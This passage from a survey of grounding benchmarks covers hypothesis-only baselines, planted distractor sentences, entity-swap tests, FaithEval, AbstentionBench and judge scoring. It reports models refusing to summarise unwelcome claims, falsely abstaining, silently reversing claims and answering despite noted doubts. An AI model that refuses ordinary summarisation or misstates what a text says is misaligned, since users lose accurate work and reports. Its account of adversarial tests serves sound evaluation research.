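\text{either is enough:}&\quad \min(p_v,p_t)-p_0\\
\text{image is enough:}&\quad p_v-\max(p_t,p_0)\\
\text{text is enough:}&\quad p_t-\max(p_v,p_0)\\
\text{both needed:}&\quad p_{vt}-\max(p_v,p_t).
\end{aligned}$$

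Suppose the probabilities for a question are 0.25 with neither input, 0.30 with the image, 0.90 with the text and 0.95 with both. The scores are then 0.05, −0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, so SRCoD classifies the question as answerable from the text alone. Including $p_0$ helps keep lucky guesses from counting as evidence that an input is enough.

In a published example, a question about the capital of Wyoming comes with a map that highlights the state. SRCoD concludes that either input is enough to answer, since each identifies the state and a model can recall its capital.

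To test the method, Zhang and colleagues had people sort 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks by which inputs each question required. SRCoD's labels matched theirs on 61.3% of the questions, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method and 25% for random sorting. On MMMU, the match was 54.8%, only 4.5 points higher than for a simple comparison of the models' raw scores. The human labels are also uncertain, because whether someone can answer from the text alone depends on what they already know. Since SRCoD's labels differ from the human ones on nearly four questions in ten, it is better suited to choosing questions for people to check than to deleting them automatically.

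## How text-only benchmarks test the same thing

Researchers also use blind tests, misleading cues and swapped inputs to check whether text-only models base their answers on the passage or document they are given. A model can fail to make out a small object in a photograph, but it receives every word of a passage exactly as written, so text versions rule out misperception as the reason for a wrong answer.

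### Hypotheses without premises

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. It should need both sentences to do this. In 2018, two groups tested whether both were needed by training classifiers that received only the hypothesis.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, the program chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

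The clues came from the online workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the possible one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one is that she is not taking money for them. Many workers used vaguer words to write true hypotheses, added a purpose to write possible ones and added a negation to write false ones. Even the word "cat" was a clue that a hypothesis was false, probably because so many of the premises described dogs.

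In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a model given only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. On a dataset about what verbs imply, the model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for any system (80.6%).

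To see how far full models relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test by whether their word-counting program got each item right. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the items the program got right and 72.7% on the rest. They conclude that the models rely heavily on the clues. But a model that merely reproduced the program's answers would have scored zero on the second group, so the 72.7% is also evidence that this model used the premises. (Researchers still dispute how much a partial-input test reveals about a model that gets the full input.)

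Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, audited tests in which a model answers questions about a passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in the bAbI benchmark, models that received the passage without the question scored above 50%. In another benchmark, with stories of 20 sentences, models given only the last sentence of a story achieved accuracy comparable to models given the whole story. Partial input was less effective on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

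Blind audits predate these papers. In 2015, the VQA paper reported a score for answering questions about images from the question alone. Hypothesis-only models are still used. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one to help train another model to rely less on the clues.

### A distracting sentence

Researchers planted misleading cues in text four years before the handwritten labels that fooled CLIP. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. One paragraph mentions that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. After the addition of "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a leading model changed its answer from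 "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean."

A program drafted each sentence by replacing the main words of the question with similar or opposite ones, choosing a fake answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. People then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. Up to five versions remained for each question, and the attack used the one that lowered the model's score most.

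The F1 score measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The average across 16 models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. With a randomly chosen sentence instead of the most harmful one, the published scores average 46.6%, so about a quarter of the drop came from searching for the sentence that hurt each model most. People's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% with a random sentence, which shows that the paragraphs were still clear.

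As with planted speech, a model that ignored its input and answered from its memory of the game would have been right. Jia and Liang use the term "overstability" for a model's failure to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Noise attacks on images exploit the opposite weakness, where the model's answer changes even though the meaning of the image stays the same.

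### Changing a name in the passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model answers from memory or from the passage it is given by changing the answer in the passage. A program finds questions whose answer is a name, date or number, and replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one example, the program replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaration of war on Germany in 1917, but a model asked whom the US fought still answers "Germany".

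Longpre and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of altered passages on which the model repeats the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute, their memorization ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

A model trained on general questions repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models also repeated it more often. On questions from the training set, or questions whose answers had appeared there, the rate rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

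The memorized answers came mostly from the question-answering training data. For one model, the ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in that data and 1.5% on the others. Adding altered passages to the training set lowered the 27.1% figure to 1.9%.

The ratio leaves out a third common outcome, in which the model gives neither answer. For example, one model was asked what "El Pollo Loco" means and given a passage in which "Chile" replaced "The Crazy Chicken". It answered "the oiled bird". The program that altered the passages may have caused some of these failures. People found the expected answer in 82% of a sample of altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

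Models also rely less on memory when several sources agree. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models many passages at once and found a memorization ratio of only 2% to 15% when it altered all of them. When it altered only some, the models were biased towards the original answer.

### Two meanings of hallucination

With the altered passage about the war, the answer "Taiwan" is false but supported by the passage, while "Germany" is true but unsupported. People call both faults "hallucination". *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual hallucination, which conflicts with established knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the text provided. Only faithfulness hallucination is a failure of grounding. The paper swaps the two terms once in its review of earlier work.

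Most documents are accurate, so a model usually gives the same answer whether it reads the document or relies on memory. To tell the two apart, a benchmark needs some documents that are wrong or that leave out the answer.

A model can also become more accurate about the world while becoming less faithful to the documents it is given. Suppose it answers from memory whenever it knows a fact and otherwise follows the document. If it knows 40% of the facts in a test, it follows 60% of the altered documents. If it knows 90% after more training, it follows only 10%, although its way of choosing between memory and the document hasn't changed. Training a model to follow every document would make it more faithful but less accurate, because it would repeat the documents' errors.

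A model can avoid this trade-off if the instructions specify which source to use, since it can draw on memory for one request and on the document for another. But developers mostly reward accuracy about the world. *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and benchmark of hallucination, gives this as a reason why models do so poorly with documents that contain false information.

### FaithEval's three kinds of document

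FaithEval has about 4,900 questions with passages that a language model rewrote or invented:

- In 2,400 of them, the passage lacks the answer. One passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled or took transit in 2015, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009.
- In 1,500, two documents disagree. The tiger in *Life of Pi* is Richard Parker in one and William Shakespeare in the other.
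- In 1,000, the passage contradicts common knowledge. One presents evidence that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a branch floats.

The prompt tells the model to use only the passage. For the first two kinds, it also tells the model to answer "unknown" or "conflict" where appropriate, so the right response is clear.

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 and earlier. Removing the answer from the passage lowered accuracy by between 13.6 and 68.4 points, with the largest drop in Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, from 75.8% to 7.4%. When the documents conflicted, the GPT-4 models averaged 89% and the Phi-3 models about 6%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the common-knowledge questions correctly without a passage. When given a false passage, it gave the passage's answer, which then counted as correct, only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample.

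More recent figures for leading models are scarce. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), a paper on a training method, reprints the original scores for false passages and notes that more powerful models often do worse. This pattern holds in some model families but not all. The larger model scored lower in Llama-3.1 (55.2% compared with 68.5%), Phi-3 and GPT-4o, but the two sizes of Gemma 2 tied and the larger Command R did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test, scored 73.9%. Size helped on passages without an answer, where the larger Llama-3.1 scored about ten points higher than the smaller one. A model that knows more has more to override when a passage is false, but its extra knowledge does not cause this problem when the passage lacks an answer.

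In FaithEval, adding the instruction that warns about conflicts also lowered accuracy on ordinary passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Some of this loss is probably false abstention, where the model reports a conflict that isn't there.

### Questions that cannot be answered

Text-only benchmarks have asked questions that the passage doesn't answer since at least SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions to the original set, as described in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019). *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. In one example, a user says their dog was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

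Some of the questions are unrelated to grounding, such as those that depend on personal opinion or that nobody can answer. Others lack a necessary detail or contain a false premise. Three of the datasets consist of mathematics and science exam questions with everything before the final question deleted, which is close to withholding an image.

The main score, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem. Answerable questions serve as controls, and most models seldom abstained on them. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with people on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

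Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often wrote out doubts and then gave a definite answer, as in the license plate example from PVFH-Bench. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even when their internal states indicate that a problem is unsolvable.

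In FaithEval, however, asking models to explain their answers step by step improved their results on passages without an answer, though the best still scored only 71.8%. The difference may come from FaithEval's prompt, which offers "unknown" as a possible answer and so gives models an accepted way to indicate that the passage lacks one.

OpenAI ran AbstentionBench on GPT-5's reasoning version, which reached 53% recall, compared with 44% for o3. This gain was much smaller than the drop in deceptive replies about missing charts. GPT-5 also improved more on factual accuracy than on abstention. In a test on typical ChatGPT requests with web browsing available, the share of its factual claims that contained errors was 65% lower than o3's.

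### False premises and unwelcome claims in 2026

Some text tests now use the same contrast between explicit and implicit queries. For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked models two questions about each of a set of invented concepts, theories and studies. The direct question asks whether the thing exists, and the indirect one assumes it does, for example by asking how people usually apply it. A model fails if it rejects the premise when asked directly but accepts it when asked indirectly. This measures inconsistency on each item, whereas the published rates for AHA-Eval give only a rough minimum for how often it occurs. Anthropic had made the test harder because its models had nearly stopped failing the earlier version, and Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models tested. But these premises are about the world, so a model checks them against its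 memory, and passing is no evidence that it would check a premise about a document or a recording.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models summarise documents faithfully. Its dataset has 940 pairs of short reports, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two reports in a pair differ only in whether the claim agrees with what models take to be true. The model's summary should convey the claim accurately in both cases.

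All 22 models and training versions summarized claims that fit their priors more faithfully than claims that did not. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 points and was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was faithful to about 99% of the reports that fit its priors and 66.7% of the others. In several model families, larger models had larger gaps. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for the smaller Llama-3.1 and 26.1 for the larger. Nearly all summaries of political and historical disputes, on which the models had no firm prior, were faithful.

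The gap also widened sharply when developers trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For the largest model in the open Tulu-3 family, it grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during this training. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that such training penalises accurate summaries of harmful claims, and that the effect generalises more widely. If so, training that makes a model less likely to spread falsehoods can also make it less reliable at reporting what a text says.

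The models failed in different ways, though. On reports with unsafe or sensitive claims, the Tulu-3 model silently reversed the claim 47% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 1.3% of the time but refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time. A silent reversal is ungrounded in the strict sense, because the summary is much the same whichever report the model receives. A refusal triggered by the claim depends closely on the report and is visible to the user. Much of Claude's gap therefore reflects a disagreement about how a model should handle a false claim, and is little evidence that Claude failed to read the claim.

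That dispute matters most in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues ask models to compare treatments using counterfactual evidence from clinical trials, and question whether a model should follow the text when doing so would be unsafe. A model summarizing a false study should report what the study claims, but it should tell a patient asking for advice that the claim is wrong.

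Disbelief has a much smaller effect when the material is plainer. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested how faithfully models turn short lists of facts into sentences. When the facts were true, one judge's average score was 4.41 if the model believed them and 4.22 if it took them to be counterfactual.

### The same attacks in text, images and sound

The table gives an example of each attack in the three kinds of input.

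| Attack | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent content | FaithEval's passages without an answer | POPE, HalluScope | AHA-Eval's absent sounds |
| Planted cue | "Jeff Dean" sentence | Misleading written words in SCAM | AHA-Eval's planted speech |
| Removal | AbstentionBench's exam questions without their details | Phantom-0 | Questions with silence in place of the recording |
| Swap | Germany changed to Taiwan | Five-legged animals, swapped X-rays | Paired recordings with one sound removed |
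| Partial-input audit | Hypothesis-only classifiers | Question-only models on VQA | MMAU without audio |

Text-only benchmarks match multimodal attacks least closely when the attack removes the input. A request to read the license plate in a photograph makes no sense without the photograph, but "Whom did the US fight in World War I?" is a reasonable question without a passage, and a model can fairly answer it from memory. A text test of removal therefore has to use questions that can't be answered without a detail they leave out, like the dog's weight.

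Swapping text also differs from swapping images, because a document contains claims that a model may have good reason to doubt. In one of Longpre and colleagues' deliberately absurd substitutions, for example, the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. A photograph usually contains no claims, so if an animal in a picture has five legs, the right answer to "How many legs does it have?" is five, however odd the picture.

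### Checking words and checking perceptions

Testers can compare an answer with a passage word by word. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, labels each step as faithful if the documents support every claim in it, directly or by valid deduction. Labeling still takes judgment because a paraphrase or an inference may not match any sentence exactly, but testers can settle a disputed label by quoting the passage. For FaithEval's false passages, Ming and colleagues could use a program to check that all the words of the expected answer appeared in the text.

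Pictures and recordings have no such wording to quote, so testers depend on labels, which can omit a hi-hat or list parsley as broccoli. The model may also fail to perceive a detail, such as a dog's fifth leg, whereas it is certain to receive a changed name in a passage. Billa's control experiment shows how much this can matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript far less often when the true source was text instead of a recording.

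People find sound harder to judge, too. Before disputed items were discarded, agreement among Yang and colleagues' annotators was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for sound, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their automatic checker's F1 score fell more steeply, from 83% on descriptions of images to 77% on video and 74% on sound. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the weaker models available for checking audio. A model used as a judge is therefore more likely to misinterpret the input in an audio suite than in a text suite.

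## How attacks are scored and what a score shows

Most suites report one of three scores. The attack success rate is the share of attack items on which the model accepts the false content. Paired accuracy is the share of matched pairs, such as one recording with a dog and one without, for which the model answers both correctly. The with-input gap is a model's accuracy with the image or sound minus its accuracy on the same questions without it.

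### A perfect score for always saying no

Suppose a suite covers 100 sounds and has two recordings for each, one with the sound and one without it. The question is always whether the sound is present. The table shows how four imaginary models would score, in per cent.

| Model | Attack success rate | Present sounds recognised | Both recordings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "not present" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
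| Always says "present" | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Listens, with some errors | 10 | 80 | 70 to 80 |

The model that always says "not present" gets a perfect attack success rate and beats the one that listens. It also fails every positive control. Paired accuracy exposes it in a single number. (The last cell is a range because the listening model's two kinds of error may or may not fall on the same pairs.)

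Seth and colleagues don't report accuracy on sounds that are present, so a model could get a low rate in their table by listening carefully or by habitually denying that it hears a sound. Implicit queries need positive controls too. For the clip of ocean waves, one control would be "How far away do the waves seem to be?" A model that rejected the premise of every question would fail it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, give a model two opposing claims about one picture, for example that the cup is left of the bowl and that it is right of it. They sort each pair of answers into one of four groups: both correct, both reversed, both "yes" or both "no". Two "no" answers suggest that the model tends to deny claims, while two reversed answers suggest that it has the relation backwards.

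### What the gap leaves out

The with-input gap is a net figure, the gains from adding the input minus the losses. On MMAU, an audio benchmark that Foo and colleagues audited, eight models averaged 24 points more with the recording than without it. Adding the recording changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29.1% of the questions, so it must have changed a right answer to a wrong one on about 5%. Lucky guesses account for some of both changes. On the open-ended questions of another benchmark, MMAU-Pro, the models scored slightly higher without the audio (67.9%) than with it (66.0%).

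Unusable replies also distort the gap. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, a Llama model from NVIDIA scored 24% on questions with two possible answers, below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because many of its replies were in an invalid format. Adding a hint raised its score by at least 16 points, even when the hint had the two objects the wrong way round. Removing an image could change the format of a model's replies in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues calculated gaps only from questions with a usable reply in both conditions. For GPT-5.5, this left 805 of about 4,750 questions, which they warn are not a random sample.

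The size of the gap also depends on what replaces the input. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that severe damage to the images hardly lowered accuracy on its yes/no questions, while removing the images brought every model close to chance. A tester who used only damaged images would conclude that the models barely use vision. The models may rely on coarse features that survive the damage, which would explain both results.

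### How judges decide and how researchers check them

AHA-Eval uses GPT-5.2 as the judge and gives it the correct information about the clip along with the model's reply. Seth and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with people's on 200 randomly chosen examples and found 92.4% agreement. This figure may be an average over several people, since no whole number of examples out of 200 gives exactly 92.4%. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could easily be four points higher or lower.

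The agreement rate doesn't show which way the judge errs. If the judge mistook 7.6% of correct rejections for acceptances, a perfect model would have an attack success rate of 7.6%. This error can't be that common on every kind of question, because Audio Flamingo 3's measured attack success rate was only 1.90% on direct questions about random sounds. The disagreements are probably concentrated in longer replies to implicit queries and planted speech, where the error rate may well be higher than 7.6%.

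Raw agreement also depends on how common each verdict is. Two judges who each said "accepted" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for identical verdicts and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) had two people code 150 cases in which a model answered a question once with the real picture and once with a black one. The coders agreed 90.0% of the time on whether the answer had changed, and 91.3% of the time on whether it was direct, hedged or no answer at all. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was lower for the second judgment (0.75) than for the first (0.84).

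The alternative to an AI judge is usually string matching, in which a program looks for the right option in the reply. It often fails when a model answers at length. Foo and colleagues had people mark 185 audio answers that were hard for such a program to parse. Their AI judge agreed with the people on 97.2% of them, and string matching on only 26.0%. String matching would do much better on a random sample. The judge's 97.2% isn't comparable with the 92.4% for AHA-Eval, because working out which option a reply chose is easier than deciding whether it accepts a premise. Foo and colleagues use string matching first and the judge only when string matching can't extract an answer.

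### When the scoring rule decides the result

People and judges can agree closely and still apply a doubtful rule. Suppose 100 music clips begin with a planted voice saying that a dog is barking, and a model describes each clip. In 30 replies it reports a barking dog, in 40 it reports that a woman says she hears one, and in the other 30 it doesn't mention a dog. The attack success rate is 30% if only endorsing the claim counts as acceptance, and 70% if repeating it counts too. A reply such as "a woman points out a barking dog" could be read as endorsing the claim or only repeating it.

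Seth and colleagues publish a case that shows how hard this can be. In the clip, a voice asks about a car horn, and the rest is music. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed the voice, then described a loud, piercing "horn" wailing over a blues band. When asked about the car horn, it placed the sound between 8 and 12 seconds, after the speech had ended. The second answer is wrong, but the first might describe a real instrument, since musicians also call brass instruments and saxophones horns.

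Hong and Quan changed a scoring rule after publication and reported the effect. They were measuring how often nine open models detect that a picture is black but still invent an answer. Earlier versions of the paper counted a case if the model assigned its own reply a higher probability than a stock refusal. A model's own reply nearly always passes that test, even when it is itself a refusal, so the rule misclassified 4,299 refusals. Judging the same replies by their content cut the rate from 75.9% to 28.1% of 9,000 cases, and from 98.9% to 0.9% for the larger Qwen3-VL model. It also reversed the earlier finding that more accurate models invent answers in this way more often; the corrected version found that they do so less often.

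The right answer can also depend on a single word of the question. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, on figures in which equal things look unequal. The models gave the answer that the illusion suggests in at most 13% of cases when asked about the physical fact, but in 71% to 89% when asked how the figure looked, even when the prompt stated the true answer. Counting all of these answers as errors would penalise models for describing an illusion correctly.

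That experiment has good controls. On figures with a real difference of 10%, Sonnet and the reasoning version of Haiku chose the larger side at least 99% of the time, so they could detect a difference of that size. Haiku without reasoning chose it 77% of the time. Its answers on the illusions also didn't follow the features that cause the illusions, which suggests it was mostly favouring one side of the picture.

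### Being able to ignore an input and ignoring it

Even a well-judged blind test doesn't show what a model does when it has the input. If a model gets most of a benchmark right without the images, some researchers infer that it ignores them, while others reply that it may use them whenever they are present. This dispute began with tests of natural language inference, where a model judges a hypothesis against a premise.

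Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset with a low blind score can still contain shortcuts. They made three copies of each hypothesis and replaced the premises with the correct labels, "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A model that receives only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, but a model that receives both parts can score 100% by copying the premise.

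Real data contain milder versions. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which solves about 15% of the items the first model missed. One such item has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". People in the training captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly chose "contradiction". A full model could use the same shortcut, and a blind test would not reveal it.

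Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argued against the opposite inference, that a model trained on items with giveaways must rely on them. They compared a full model to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. The student would have to use the giveaways if the rest of the question were missing, but with the whole question might still learn to do the task properly. To test this, they took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model got right, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks an ox in a green field, and in the new one the ox carries her through the Sahara.

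A model that followed only the hypothesis would get almost all of these wrong. Their full model, RoBERTa, got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right, so it clearly used the premises. But that was down from 91% on the ordinary test, and it got only 42% of the items whose answer changed from "neutral" to "entailment", although the paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since some of the remaining errors probably come from the model letting the hypothesis override the premise.

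*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to ten datasets by replacing each item's premise, passage or picture with one from another item chosen at random. Results varied widely between datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, models could do very well from partial input, yet models that used the full input changed their answers after at least 97.6% of swaps. On MultiNLI, the figure was 47% to 82%. Two image models changed their answers after about 64% and 65% of picture swaps, while a small manual check suggests that about 84% of the answers should have changed.

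Passing a swap test doesn't prove understanding either. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that only checks whether two texts share words would notice nearly every random swap. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It describes a useful complementary test that moves a suspected cue and leaves the error where it is, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

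### Does the answer follow the prior?

A model may give the same answer with and without a picture because it ignores the picture, or because the picture confirms what it would have guessed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from the output alone which of these happened. Comparing the two answers helps only if the tester also knows when the guess made without the picture was right.

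In September, Cheng and Lerch (2026) applied this idea to Qwen2-Audio, an older audio model, in *Don't CLAP*. They took 400 ten-second music recordings, each with two instruments, and wrote a true caption and a false one with the instruments exchanged, such as "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" and "a distorted piano and a clean guitar". They recorded which caption the model preferred without the audio and then with it. Kappa measures how closely the two sets of choices agree, beyond what the two accuracies alone would predict. The other figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

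| What the captions exchange | Without audio | With audio | Kappa | With audio, text-only choice right | With audio, text-only choice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 68.2 | 63.9 | 0.03 | 65 | 62 |
| Which instrument leads | 67.9 | 72.0 | 0.46 | 86 | 42 |
| Which instrument enters first | 57.3 | 69.0 | 0.57 | 92 | 38 |

The with-input gap would give almost exactly the wrong impression here. It is largest for the order of entry, where the model's choices with the audio follow its text-only choices most closely, and negative for timbre, where they hardly follow them at all. The blind score can also mislead. For the order of entry it is 57.3%, so the text offers little help in finding the right answer, but the model still favored certain answers from the text alone and mostly gave the same ones with the audio.

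The last two columns show this. A model that relied on the recording should do equally well whether its text-only choice was right or wrong. Averaging the two columns removes the advantage of a good prior and gives 63% to 65% for all three properties. The model still makes some use of the audio, because a model that only repeated its prior would score 0% in the last column.

Cheng and Lerch then built a stricter test of order from 300 pairs of mixes. The two mixes in a pair come from one track and differ only in which instrument enters first, so each caption is correct for one of them. Qwen2-Audio scored 53.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They caution that these edited mixes differ from the original recordings, which might explain part of the drop from 65%. The main experiment also used different prompts with and without audio. The model compared two captions when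 it had no audio, but judged one caption at a time when it did. That difference could have lowered kappa, but it can't easily explain why kappa is so much lower for timbre than for the other two.

### Three causes of one wrong answer

The attack success rate counts failures with different causes as the same. If a model reports seagulls in a clip that contains only waves, it may have mistaken the sound of the waves for gulls, which is failed perception. It may have detected only waves but answered from its prior that beaches have gulls. Or it may have detected that there were no gulls but gone along with a question that assumed them, which is deference to the user's premise. The table gives a control for each cause.

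| Cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failed perception | Make the evidence clearer, for example by cropping to the object | The error disappears |
| Prior overrides perception | Swap in an input where the prior's answer is wrong but the evidence is plain | The model repeats its blind answer |
| Deference | Replace the premise with a neutral question about the same input | The error disappears |

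The causes can combine. If a model's prior gives odds of nine to one in favour of gulls, and the recording is three times as likely without gulls as with them, the model should still favour gulls by three to one. Whether to blame the prior or the weak evidence then depends partly on how the two causes are defined.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, vary the evidence and the user's claim separately. They generated 124 scenes, each with an unusual object that is present and a typical one that they had edited out. The model has to say whether each object is there. To test perception, they crop the picture around the present object. To test deference, they add a claim such as "I am certain there is no object in the image", in three degrees of certainty. (They call these claims "contextual priors", but they are premises from the user in the sense used here.)

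GPT-5.2 recognised 87.5% of the objects in the cropped pictures and scored 84.6% for resisting the false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 got 88.7% and 81.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% and 91.5%. InstructBLIP-7B, a much older model, scored 89.1% for recognition but only 8.4% for resistance. Its high recognition score could come from a tendency to answer "yes", because the test uses only objects that are present and a model that always answered "yes" would get 100%. Other versions of InstructBLIP are known for saying "yes" too often. Testing it on cropped pictures without the object would show whether it recognises the objects or just tends to say "yes".

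DO-Bench provides more convincing evidence by combining both changes for four sizes of InternVL2.5. Cropping reduced false denials at every level of certainty, and stronger claims increased them even in the closest crops. Poor perception alone can't explain the increase, because the picture and the object stayed the same.

A test of deference also needs a neutral version to show whether hints help or harm. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Qwen3's accuracy was five points higher with hints that kept the objects in the question's order than with hints that swapped them. Compared with no hint, the hints that kept the order changed accuracy by −0.7 points and the swapped ones by −5.7, so nearly all of the difference came from the swapped hints lowering accuracy.

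A model's written reasoning can also help separate the causes of a wrong answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' PVFH-Bench examples, the model described an object as "a newspaper or a large magazine" and then treated it as the magazine in the question. Its perception was uncertain, and the question's premise decided the answer. In the license plate example, the model noted that there was no plate and answered anyway, which is a clearer case of deference to the premise.

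Researchers can also look for the evidence inside open models. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that they could read the visual details needed for the right answer from the middle layers of three models, although these details had little effect on the output until the last layers. This rules out the simplest kind of perception failure, but it doesn't show that the models could have used the details, because a separate classifier may extract information that the network itself cannot use.

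### People and models on PRISMM-Bench

To say whether a model depends too little on its input, it helps to know how much people depend on theirs. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, collected 384 inconsistencies that reviewers had spotted in machine-learning papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. In the main task, the model sees the relevant excerpts and chooses which of four descriptions of the inconsistency is right. Their visual reliance ratio is

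$$R=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

The ratio has the same form as the chance correction for blind tests, with the blind score in place of the guessing rate. Eight researchers scored 27.5% without the excerpts and 77.5% with them, so their reliance was 50/72.5, or 69.0%. The best model, InternVL3.5-8B, reached 53.5%. Selch and colleagues conclude that people rely more on visual evidence. But many of the excerpts are text, so the ratio measures reliance on the paper as a whole.

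The figures for both people and models in this comparison are less certain than they look. Each person answered ten questions, five of them with the short excerpts, so the 77.5% comes from 40 answers and is compatible with any reliance from about 50% to 87%. On all 384 inconsistencies, InternVL3.5-8B had a reliance of 17.1%, and the highest among the four models tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 43.8%. These results strengthen the conclusion, but nobody tested people on the full set.

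Scores also depend on the format of the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had drafted the options, got 57.6% right without any excerpts. After Selch and colleagues rewrote the options as uniform lists of labelled fields, it got 34.0%, so the new format removed some clues. It also made the task harder, lowering the accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B with the excerpts from 76.3% to 47.4%. In the comparison with people, the new format raised the reliance of InternVL3.5-38B, calculated with the formula above, from 49% to 61%, which is higher than the 53.5% given for the best model. The people saw only ordinary sentences.

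### Sample size, wording and leaked items

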